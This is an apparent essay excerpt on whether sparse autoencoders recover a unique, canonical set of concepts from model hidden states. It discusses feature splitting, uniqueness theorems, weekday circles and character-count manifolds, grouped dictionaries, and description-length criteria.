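The embedding models in these experiments summarise a whole text in one vector and don't use it to predict the next token. Their vectors may represent topics more tidily than a language model's hidden states do in the middle of a sentence. Chanin and colleagues had earlier found more absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, whereas the widest SAEs did best in these experiments. The difference could come from the type of model, k, or how each group presented the words. Peng and colleagues suggest testing hidden states inside language models next.

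Another weakness of the analysis of molecules is that nobody knows the real atoms, so Peng and colleagues used the latents of the widest Gemini SAE in their place. For example, one latent in the 4,096-wide SAE responds to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Its direction is approximately a sum of 17 latents from the widest SAE, including a separate one for each of these meanings. The wider dictionary therefore separates meanings that the narrower one mixed, but this doesn't show that the separation is complete, since a dictionary of a million latents might break up some of the stand-in atoms too.

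The baselines for the three predictions also don't include an untrained model, so the tests don't show whether latents persist across widths because of concepts the model has learned or because of regularities in the text and the SAE method. One could check by training SAEs on the embeddings that a model with random weights produces for the same texts. If their latents persisted just as often, the persistence would tell us little about the concepts a trained model has learned.

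Peng and colleagues hypothesize that all models that use sparse representations share the same atoms. If so, SAEs for different models should also agree. In the widest SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron, about 11,000 latents, or 8 percent, had a match in the other SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the number to 27,000, or about 21 percent, which still leaves most latents in both dictionaries unmatched. The matches include concepts as specific as trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry.

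### Can splitting stop if it never has to?

Dorrell's result seems to contradict the idea of a unique set of concepts. With an L1 penalty and unlimited width, the best dictionary keeps splitting latents until each ray of data has its own, whereas Peng and colleagues expect latents to settle on the atoms. These predictions differ because the two theories measure sparsity differently.

For captions about "blue" and "square", adding a merged latent for each ratio of the two lowers an L1 penalty. With a fixed limit of K = 2 active latents instead, merged latents bring no benefit, because the two original latents already reconstruct every such caption exactly and there is no penalty to lower by using only one.

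The fixed limit removes the incentive to merge, but it doesn't rule out merged latents. A very wide dictionary could give each of the 15 pairs of words its own two latents, neither of which is an atom, and still use only two per caption. The separation condition excludes such a dictionary because some of its latents would be linearly dependent. For example, the two latents for the blue-square plane and the two for the blue-triangle plane would all lie in the three-dimensional space of blue, square and triangle, and four vectors in three dimensions are always linearly dependent.

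Ordinary TopK training limits the number of active latents but doesn't enforce the separation condition. The limit, k, also has to be right. If k is below the true K, merging two latents leaves room for a third, which restores the incentive to merge. So the theory gives a reason why splitting might stop in dictionaries that meet certain conditions, but researchers can't yet check those conditions.

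Peng and colleagues found some evidence that latents stop splitting. As their SAEs widened, the number of common latents stayed about the same and the additional latents were rarer. They compared this with k-means clustering, which assigns each input to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and so resembles a dictionary with one active latent per input. There, all the clusters tended to shrink as their number grew. Peng and colleagues point out that part of this contrast is built in, because the width and k limit how common the average latent can be.

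### The theorem fails for strictly on/off concepts

Suppose the captions no longer vary in emphasis, so that each word is either present at strength 1 or absent. Each pair of words then produces a single hidden state, so there are only 15. A dictionary with one latent per pair reproduces each state exactly with one active latent, while the dictionary of six words uses two.

This rival meets the separation condition. With one active latent per input, the condition applies only to pairs of latents. Two latents that share a word have a cosine of 0.5, and the rest are at right angles, so any γ up to about 0.71 satisfies it. The rival is exact and uses fewer active latents than the original dictionary. The theorem would rule this out if the inputs were rich, but they are not rich because all captions about blue and square now sit at one point, and a single line through zero contains it. The inputs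 fall short in this way whenever K is at least 2 and the concepts are strictly on or off, even if every combination occurs.

The nine coloured shapes form a rival dictionary of the same kind, which also meets the separation condition for γ up to 0.71. Absorption also becomes possible again, as in the earlier example where "dog" and "labrador" always had strength 1.

The theorem therefore depends mainly on graded strengths, and how much they vary matters in practice. Suppose "blue" and "square" take strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of each other, as in Peng and colleagues' simulations. A single "blue square" latent then leaves 12.5 percent of the squared length of the hidden states unexplained. If the strengths vary only between 0.9 and 1.1, it leaves about 0.17 percent. The theorem applies in both cases because it assumes exact reconstruction. But a real SAE may leave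 more than a quarter of the variance unexplained, and an error of 0.17 percent would be too small to notice by comparison.

### When on/off concepts do have a unique list

Mathematicians have studied strictly on/off concepts separately. Kueng and Tropp (2019), in *Binary Component Decomposition Part II*, start from a matrix C, which we can think of as having one hidden state in each row. They ask when one can write it in only one way as

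C = Z Wᵀ

where the entries of Z are all 0 or 1. Each column of Z then records which inputs contain a given concept, and the matching column of W is that concept's direction. The directions can be any vectors, so this is the sum formula with on/off variables.

Their theorem has two conditions. No direction may be a weighted sum of the others, so there can't be more concepts than dimensions. And the concepts must vary independently enough that the following columns are linearly independent:

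- a column of ones,
- the column of Z for each concept,
- for each pair of concepts, a column that is 1 where both are present and 0 elsewhere.

If both conditions hold, the shortest exact list of concepts is unique apart from its order, and an algorithm can find it in reasonable time.

Two concepts A and B meet the theorem's conditions if they occur in all four combinations and their directions aren't parallel. The theorem then selects {A, B} over {A, A xor B}. It also excludes the list "A and B", "A without B" and "B without A", but only because that list has three concepts where two are enough.

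The coloured shapes don't meet the conditions. No shape is both red and green, so the column for that pair contains only zeros. The shortest list isn't unique either. We can drop "triangle", add its direction to each colour, and subtract it from "circle" and "square". A blue triangle is then just "blue", a blue square is still "blue" plus "square", and five variables reproduce all nine hidden states. By symmetry, we could have dropped any other colour or shape instead.

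Most lists of everyday concepts would fail for similar reasons. Any two concepts that never occur together give a column of zeros. If one concept implies another, as "labrador" implies "dog", the column for the pair is identical to the one for "labrador". The limit on the number of concepts is just as restrictive. It allows at most 768 for GPT-2 small, which excludes superposition.

Related results don't remove these restrictions. *Binary Component Decomposition Part I* (Kueng and Tropp, 2021) treats a symmetric version of the problem, which corresponds to knowing only the inner products between hidden states when the concepts' directions are at right angles. *Linear Independence of Random Boolean Tensor Powers at the Dimension Threshold* (2026) applies Kueng and Tropp's method to random patterns, in which each concept would be present in about half of the inputs. *Matrix factorization with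 Binary Components* (2014) proves uniqueness under separability, which for on/off concepts means that each one occurs alone in at least one input. In our example, no colour occurs without a shape, and a hidden state computed from real text is unlikely to contain only one concept.

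## Are on/off variables the right form for what a model represents?

A list of on/off variables can record which day of the week a text mentions, but not that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Hidden states may contain this information. If they do, asking which list is canonical may be the wrong question.

Hidden states can depart from the on/off picture in three ways. In the mildest, the list of directions stays the same, but each variable measures how much of a concept is present. Shi and colleagues give each concept a numerical value in their standard model of superposition, and the uniqueness theorem in the previous section depends on these values being graded.

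A concept may also need several dimensions that mean little separately. It then adds a point in a plane or a larger subspace to the hidden state:

h(x) ≈ b + Σ Vᵢ fᵢ(x), summed over the concepts present in x

The columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the subspace of concept i, and fᵢ(x) gives a position within it. When each Vᵢ has a single column and each fᵢ(x) is 0 or 1, this is the original sum formula.

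Finally, the positions may form a continuous curve or surface, called a manifold. Points between the familiar values then also have a meaning, just as 20.5 degrees is a temperature between 20 and 21.

### Seven days on a circle

Any two directions span a plane, so a plane isn't evidence of a two-dimensional concept. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts a and b in either of two ways:

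- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The distribution is a mixture of two sets of points that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. Their example is the breed of a dog, when each breed has its own direction.

Colour and shape together form a reducible feature if writers vary them independently.

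Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting them. To test for independence, they rotate the axes to find the lowest mutual information between the coordinates, which is how much knowing one coordinate narrows down the other. To test for a mixture, they find the thin band that contains the largest share of the points. A circle is hard to reduce either way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two options for the other, and no thin band contains most of the points.

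To find candidates, they grouped the latents of GPT-2 SAEs by the similarity of their directions and looked at what each group contributes to the hidden state. The groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each form a circle in calendar order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models calculate with such circles, using questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In both models, they moved the hidden state to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having the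 circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

### A continuous ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's hidden state towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts but found better evidence for seven separate states.

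Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average hidden states for the seven days of the week, then moved the hidden state in an early layer along it at constant speed. The model's output changed little near each day's average and quickly between them.

They also tested whether the points between days might represent anything. Clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the circle's plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

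Phrases that express uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days either. They mostly moved the state towards the centre, along the line for one of the two days. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days.

The evidence has some limits. Moving the state along the circle in a layer close to the output produced a smoother response. The model's scores for weekday names also account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern. And weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to a continuous concept like colour.

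If there are only seven states, the circle also fails the strict definition of irreducibility, because a line can pass through two of the seven exact points, and those two then form a lower-dimensional part of a mixture. So seven on/off variables may be enough after all.

### Two ways to cut up the week

Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. The obvious list has one on/off variable per day, each with a direction that points to that day's position. Only one variable is on at a time, and its direction gives the position exactly.

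The on/off values no longer show how the days are related, because any two days differ in exactly two variables. The directions still do, with a cosine of 0.62 between neighbouring days and −0.90 between days three apart. "Two days later" is a single rotation of about 103 degrees on the circle, but with the on/off variables it takes seven separate rules, such as "if Monday, then Wednesday".

Another list has four variables, each of which is on for three consecutive days.

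| Variable | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| 3 | off | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| 4 | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |

Each day has its own pattern, and a straight line can separate each run of three days from the other four. This list preserves more of the days' order because neighbouring days differ in only one variable, except Wednesday and Thursday, which differ in two.

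But this list has no variable for Monday, and the sum formula is no longer exact. With the best directions and constant vector, it leaves about 2 percent of the variance unexplained. The runs could also begin on any day, which gives seven equally good lists, each with a different day on which every variable is off.

The first list is more natural for weekdays because a week is divided into seven days, but many quantities have no such divisions.

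### Counting characters on a curve

In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or scanned court rulings, a language model has to predict where each line will break. Its input is tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the line already has, how many fit, and whether the next word is too long. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

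"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each number of characters so far in a line, the paper averages the hidden states in an early layer. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95 percent of their variance. Replacing a hidden state's position within those six dimensions with the average for another count changes whether Haiku predicts a line break.

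Placing 150 counts along a single direction would require a very long range to keep them distinguishable, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use many dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, and it also makes the counts easier to compare with the line width. An attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, rotates the curve for character counts until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, so the match is strongest when the line is nearly full. The same rotation applies to every count, which is good evidence that the model uses the curve as a unit.

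Gurnee and colleagues also found ten latents that cover the curve in overlapping ranges. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their strengths give the position between them. Together, the ten latents reconstruct the 150 average states well, apart from slight kinks.

Gurnee and colleagues then asked whether this is just one of many ways to divide the curve. Dictionaries of three sizes had latents with very similar ranges, so they call the division "in some sense canonical". The larger dictionaries did not divide the curve more finely, although Dorrell's result for unlimited width might suggest that they would. Gurnee and colleagues hypothesise that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the ranges. If so, I would expect less agreement between dictionaries on a circle, which has no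 natural starting point.

But there was also splitting, with three latents active on the same range of roughly 20 to 45 characters. One is active at every line width, another prefers long lines, and the third prefers positions close to the end of the line. So the ranges may be stable even though the list of latents is not. The ranges are canonical for the dictionary method at best, since the attention head rotates the whole curve and does not depend on the boundaries between ranges.

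Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They say that a description by latents alone may be correct but needlessly complicated, a problem they call a "complexity tax".

### How SAEs divide other curves

Haiku's ten latents cover their curve fairly neatly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found less order in Llama 3.1 8B, where they studied concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve or surface:

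- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents is active at every point, and their strengths give the position. The group has no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover different stretches, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents are active, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

They trained SAEs of five designs and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, choosing whichever explained most of the remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when there were many more latents than dimensions, which suggests dilution. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents respond to the final digit and are active once every ten years, while others carry information about the decade.

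Part of the excess is unavoidable, because latents in these SAEs can't have negative strengths. Two latents can cover only a wedge of a plane, so representing a circle around zero takes at least three. But this adds only one latent per subspace, so it can't account for a large excess.

If many divisions of a manifold work equally well, two SAEs trained from different seeds can disagree even though both describe the model correctly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability between training runs. It can't explain all of the instability, because Song and colleagues found that SAEs also disagree on artificial data that contains only separate directions.

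### Can atoms produce a circle?

A supporter of atoms can accept that hidden states form curves and still deny that the curves are units. In Peng and colleagues' theory, atoms with correlated strengths can form a manifold without additional structure.

For example, take three atoms whose directions are at right angles, and let their strengths depend on an angle θ:

- 1 + cos θ
- 1 + cos(θ − 120°)
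- 1 + cos(θ − 240°)

These strengths are never negative, and as θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the hidden state moves around a perfect circle. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that correlations in training data can produce circular arrangements of features. So finding a circle doesn't refute the atomic theory.

But the theory can't identify the atoms in this example. Rotating all three directions together around the circle's axis by any angle produces the same circle, with θ shifted by that angle, so infinitely many sets of three atoms are equally good. The richness condition would normally rule out such alternatives, but it fails if the three atoms only ever occur together on the circle. The hidden states then determine the three-dimensional subspace and the circle within it, but not the atoms.

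One could look for texts where only one of the supposed atoms is present. If such texts exist, they are a reason to prefer that atom over its rotated versions. Otherwise, the claim that the circle is made of three particular atoms adds nothing to the description.

### Does the world come in atomic concepts?

Lewis Smith makes a more basic objection in a 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis. Smith suspects that the world doesn't divide naturally into atomic concepts, in which case there may be no complete list of them for a model to learn.

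Character counts are a useful test because we know what the model has to track. "Between 35 and 55 characters" seems to be a good example of a concept that isn't atomic. Nothing in the text changes at 35 characters, and a dictionary that divided the curve at 30 and 50 would be just as accurate. Smith's objection to a list of atomic concepts seems right here.

But it doesn't follow that the model's representation has no definite structure. The text determines how many characters a line has, and Haiku represents this number on a particular curve that its attention heads use. Weekdays are a more direct counterexample, since they divide naturally into seven and Llama's representation seems to follow that division.

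We can't learn much about "dog", Smith's own example, from either case. Gurnee and colleagues could study the curve for character counts because they knew which quantity to vary, and they warn that this becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to put on a scale. The objection is therefore strongest against treating every latent as an atom. Whether it applies to most ordinary concepts remains open.

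### Subspaces as units

If concepts can have several dimensions, a dictionary could be trained to find such concepts directly. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) arrange latents in groups of equal size and impose sparsity on the groups instead of on individual latents. The strengths within an active group can take any values, including negative ones. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) points out that a whole colour circle can then switch on as one atom of the dictionary.

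A group's overall activity is the length of its list of strengths:

‖z‖ = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_b²)

where b is the number of latents in the group. This length stays the same if we rotate the axes inside the group, so the sparsity rule has no preference for one set of axes over another. The unit is the subspace, and the individual latents are only coordinates.

Fel and colleagues tested three versions of the method on artificial data made by summing lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. On average, the groups recovered 93 to 97 percent of each shape's variance, close to the ceiling of 99 percent, while an ordinary TopK SAE recovered about 53 percent. Because the data follow the method's assumption, this shows that grouping works when the assumption holds. It doesn't show whether the assumption holds for language models.

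The tests on trained networks used image models. In DINOv3, groups used about three dimensions on average, even when each had 16 available. In InceptionV1, a single neuron or ordinary latent responds to a curved line only within a narrow range of orientations, while one group covers all 360 degrees. Concepts in language models may have a different number of dimensions.

Grouping also doesn't remove the incentive to merge concepts. One group with six dimensions could reconstruct every coloured shape, with one active group instead of separate groups for colour and shape. The test used by Engels and colleagues would split this group if colour and shape were independent in the text. But if most squares were blue, the test might count the group as irreducible even if the model had separate subspaces for colour and shape. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical.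 To show that the model treats colour and shape separately, researchers would also have to change one while holding the other fixed, do the same in reverse, and check how later layers respond.

A canonical description could then be a list of subspaces that can't be split further, together with the positions the model uses in each. These positions would form a ray for a graded concept, seven points for weekdays, and a curve for character counts. This description would be unique only up to the choice of axes within each subspace.

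This form already removes one ambiguity in the coloured shapes. The previous section showed that five on/off variables can reproduce all nine hidden states, whichever colour or shape we leave out. The variables' directions depend on that choice, but the difference between a blue square and a red square is always the same vector. The differences between the three colours span one plane and those between the three shapes span another, and both planes are the same for every choice.

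Real models may be harder to divide. For example, Haiku's latents for particular combinations of character count and line width could come from two separate curves or from a single surface.

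## Does the shortest description pick out one set of concepts?

The six colour and shape latents reconstruct every coloured shape exactly, and so do the nine composites. One way to choose between equally accurate dictionaries is to take the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits. Statisticians call this the principle of minimum description length.

The description length is the total number of bits a sender transmits so that a receiver can rebuild a long list of hidden states to within an agreed error. The sender first transmits the dictionary and then, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. Peng and colleagues instead use the phrase for the largest number of latents active on any input. They proved that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are atoms has to activate more latents at once. Counting bits puts dictionary size and the number of active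 latents on one scale.

*An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applied the minimum description length principle to sparse dictionaries before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed choosing between SAEs by description length instead of sparsity.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

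Suppose a dictionary has D latents and the sender spends B bits on the strength of each active one. The sender also has to say which latents are active, and naming one out of D takes log₂ D bits. The cost per token is then at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

A lower L0 shortens the description, but each doubling of the width adds one bit per active latent. Minimizing description length therefore penalizes extra latents, which the usual SAE loss does not do.

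Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2 small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers. They compare a public SAE with two extremes: sending the raw hidden state, and using a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

| Description | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 65 of 25,000 latents active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
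| Raw hidden state | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent per possible sequence | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The paper prints 13,993 bits for the last case. That is 7 × 1,999, so the paper appears to multiply two terms that its own formula adds. With the correct figure, the SAE still gives the shortest description, but it is only 30 percent shorter instead of ten times shorter. The comparison also favours the SAE because, as the paper acknowledges, the SAE explains 93 percent of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

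None of these figures includes the dictionary. The SAE's directions take about 134 million bits at the same precision, which adds only 0.13 bits per token if the sender transmits a billion tokens. The omission matters much more for a dictionary with one latent for each of those tokens. Naming a latent takes 30 bits, so the formula gives 37 bits per token, far less than for the SAE. But each direction is used only once, and sending it takes as many bits as sending the raw hidden state. Description length therefore rules out this kind of memorisation only if it includes the dictionary. Dorrell showed that such memorisation is optimal for an L1 penalty with unlimited width.

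### Why the latents are coded one at a time

The shortest description of a hidden state need not contain any concepts. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) reports a learned compressor that reduces GPT-2 small's hidden states at one layer from 12,288 bits per token to 150 without making the model's predictions worse. This figure isn't directly comparable with the SAE's 1,405 bits, because the layer and the measure of error are different. But it suggests that someone looking only for the shortest description would not choose a dictionary.

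Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement, which they call independent additivity. The explanation of several latents together must be approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

If "blue" and "square" are both active, for example, a reader who understands each latent should need nothing more to understand the combination. Without this property, someone studying 25,000 latents might have to check more than 300 million pairs for interactions. Ordinary SAEs have this property because their decoders add up directions, but a decoder that combined latents nonlinearly generally wouldn't.

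They infer that the description length of a set of latents is the sum of the lengths for each one. For a latent that is either on or off, and on for a share p of inputs, that length is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This inference is less certain than the requirement itself. A reader may understand two latents separately even though they often occur together, but a code that used their co-occurrence would be shorter than the sum of their separate description lengths. This difference decides most of the interesting cases.

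### When does splitting save bits?

Suppose concepts A and B each occur in 10 percent of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B". Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction.

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
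| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Sparsity favours three latents in both rows. Description length favours two latents when the concepts are independent and three when they usually occur together. Ayonrinde and colleagues see this as a way to limit undesirable splitting, since a composite has to be common enough to shorten the description. The threshold is low in this example, where splitting saves bits once A and B occur together in about 2.5 percent of inputs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.16.

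The reason for the switch becomes clearer if we compare separate coding with a joint code, which sends the whole pattern of active latents at once:

bits with separate coding = bits with a joint code + dependence between the latents

A joint code has the same length for every lossless recoding, because each recoding distinguishes the same cases. Coding the concepts separately adds length when they are statistically dependent, so the shortest description uses the list whose members are closest to independent. Garrabrant gives much the same reason for preferring colour and number to grue and bleen. For independent concepts A and B that each occur in 10 percent of inputs, {A, B} takes 0.938 bits and {A, A xor B} takes 1.149. If A and B are fair coin flips, each pair takes exactly 2 bits, so description length doesn't favour either.

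The shortest description can also pick out a bad set of concepts. When A and B occur together in 8 percent of inputs, {A, A xor B} takes 0.711 bits, fewer than {A, B}. We can rule out the xor only by also requiring the decoder to add up directions. If a language model adds one direction for A and another for B, the three-latent dictionary misdescribes the model even though it saves bits.

Hierarchies raise the same issue. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that if every bird is an animal, the sender should transmit the "bird" latent only when "animal" is active. The earlier example in which 10 percent of inputs contain a dog and 2 percent a labrador gives these costs:

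- 0.610 bits for "dog" and "labrador" coded separately
- 0.544 bits for "labrador" and "other dog" coded separately, as after absorption
- 0.541 bits for "dog", followed by "labrador" only when there is a dog

They conclude that the hierarchical version always has the shorter description. But the other version also takes 0.541 bits if the sender's code uses the fact that "labrador" and "other dog" never occur together. The saving comes from telling the receiver how the latents are related, which the sender can do with either dictionary.

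### Three descriptions of the coloured shapes

If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, each colour or shape latent is active on a third of inputs and takes 0.918 bits to encode, while each composite latent is active on a ninth and takes 0.503 bits.

| Dictionary | Latents | Bits, coded separately | Bits, joint code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | 6 | 5.51 | 3.17 |
| Nine coloured shapes | 9 | 4.53 | 3.17 |
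| Two colours and two shapes, with a constant | 4 | 3.67 | 3.17 |

With separate coding, the composites give a shorter description than the six colour and shape latents, even though colour and shape are independent. This is because the three colours aren't independent of one another. Once the receiver knows that a shape is blue, the receiver also knows that it isn't red or green, but a separate code still uses bits on "red" and "green".

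A code that knows the categories sends either one of three colours and one of three shapes, or one of nine composites. Both take 3.17 bits per token, so the size of the dictionary decides which description is shorter. If each direction has 768 numbers at 7 bits each, the dictionary of nine composites takes 16,128 more bits than the dictionary of six colour and shape latents. With separate coding of each latent, the composites make up this difference after about 16,500 tokens. With the category code, the six latents give a slightly shorter description however much data there is.

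Independent additivity doesn't determine which code to use. If we treat colour as a single unit with three values, a reader can still understand it without thinking about shape. The category code then becomes a separate code for two units, colour and shape, but these units are no longer on/off variables.

The dictionary in the last row of the table has an even shorter description. It sets the constant vector b from the sum formula to the hidden state for a red triangle, and its four latents record changes from that baseline to blue, to green, to a circle and to a square. It gives the shortest description with separate coding, and the sender transmits five vectors, including the constant, instead of six. But it has no latent for "red" or "triangle", and any other colour and shape would serve equally well as the baseline, so nine such lists tie. Like the earlier five-variable lists, they share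 only the planes of colour and shape differences.

### Strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with many combinations of width and L0, and kept those with the same reconstruction error on test images. They rounded each active latent's strength to about 5 bits, the coarsest rounding that left the error almost unchanged, and added up the latents' description lengths.

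Wide dictionaries with a low L0 had latents that looked like whole digits, as if copied from the training images, and specifying which ones were active took many bits. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had latents that looked like dots or small fragments, and sending all their strengths also took many bits. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, with latents that resembled pen strokes and could form part of several digits.

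This result is attractive because the criterion doesn't refer to strokes. But the evidence that strokes are the right units is that they look right, and there is no independent list of parts to check them against. The procedure also counts only the bits needed to describe the latents' strengths, not the dictionary itself. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so a dictionary of 1,000 latents at 8 bits per number would add roughly 100 bits per image. Including those bits would shift the optimum towards narrower dictionaries.

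### Larger networks

Fel and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the image model DINOv3, using 288 dictionaries whose latents come in groups of 1 to 32. Their total description length covers which groups are active, the values within each group, the remaining error, and the dictionary itself, whose length is divided by the number of tokens. Including the error lets them compare dictionaries that reconstruct unequally well, because the sender corrects every reconstruction to the same tolerance.

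Grouping latents saves bits because the sender names a whole group at once. With 8,192 groups of three latents, naming 16 active groups takes about 164 bits. Naming 48 active latents individually out of the same 24,576 takes about 497 bits. Larger groups also leave less error to correct, but the sender has to transmit more values for each group.

The best designs had groups of two to four dimensions, and they gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every width and sparsity tested. The best group size shrank as dictionaries widened, and it was about three dimensions in one design and one to three in another. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow and trust only the overall direction of the effect. Their results support grouping latents, but a preference for groups of three doesn't show which latents belong together. Two dictionaries could divide the hidden states differently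 and have almost the same description length.

A comparable sweep over dictionaries for a language model still seems to be missing. The closest work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), applies the criterion to a model's weights. They split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into very simple pieces, then used description length to combine pieces that the model tends to need at the same time. A constant, α, sets the trade-off between having few components and having simple ones. They did not tune it carefully, and they caution that their grouping may not be the best possible one. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the approach, describes its own α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. At α = 0, all the components merge into one piece, the whole network. A researcher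 therefore has to choose how finely to divide the model before using this criterion to identify its parts.

### The same model on different text

In the table of coloured shapes, colour and shape were independent. Suppose instead that 80 percent of squares are blue, 80 percent of circles are a second colour, and 80 percent of triangles are the third, with the rest of each shape split equally between the other two colours. Sending colour and shape as two separate units still takes 3.17 bits. Sending one of nine composites takes an average of 2.51 bits, because common combinations can have short codes. With enough data, this saving outweighs the length of the larger dictionary, and the composites give the shorter total description. Yet the language model may still add the same six directions in the same way as before.

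Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove related results for a simple model of on/off concepts whose directions are at right angles. In one example, a dictionary has only two latents for the three concepts "blue", "square" and "large". It could represent "square" and "large" correctly and leave out "blue", or it could replace "square" with "blue square". The second option has lower error exactly when more than half of squares are blue. They stress that the result depends on how often concepts occur together, and they give an example in which merging lowers the error even though the concepts are uncorrelated. They conclude that making latents purer without losing sparsity or accuracy requires different training data. However, they count active latents instead of bits and leave out the length of the dictionary, so the theorems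 don't apply directly to description length.

Mencattini and colleagues also checked whether existing interpretability scores for Gemma SAEs show this conflict between efficiency and purity. One score uses a language model to judge the latents. In 89 percent of the pairs where one TopK SAE was at least as sparse and as accurate as the other, and better on one of the two counts, that SAE also got the better score. The researchers think this suggests the score is unreliable. But their theorem limits the best SAE achievable at a given sparsity and error, and it doesn't determine how any two trained SAEs compare. The result could also mean that good compression and interpretability go together in practice, as Ayonrinde and colleagues hope.

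A description-length criterion therefore most directly identifies the concepts that are canonical for a body of text. It would identify the model's own concepts if training had led the model to use the same compact code, but that is an extra assumption.

### Does the choice of code matter?

Every code makes some descriptions short by making others long. This follows from a limit stated in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), that at most 2ᵏ candidates can have a description of k bits or fewer. Choosing a code is equivalent to assigning each description a probability, where a description with probability P has a length of −log₂ P bits. Picking a code therefore means assuming which dictionaries are more likely.

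Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, accept this and propose using it deliberately. They distinguish the number of bits needed to describe a model's parts from how hard those parts are for a person to interpret. A shorter description can be harder to interpret, and then it is an improvement only if the bits saved outweigh the added difficulty. To keep the two measures aligned, they would give short codes to the kinds of description that people tend to find interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. This is a reasonable way to find useful explanations, but if hierarchical dictionaries get short codes, finding that one gives the shortest description is weak evidence that the model has a hierarchy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls the right measure of simplicity an open question for interpretability.

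A defender of the criterion can reasonably reply that the choice of language has little effect on description length when there is enough data. A universal programming language can imitate any other language if the sender first transmits an interpreter for it. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in two universal languages therefore differ by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the data. The difference per token becomes negligible as the number of tokens grows.

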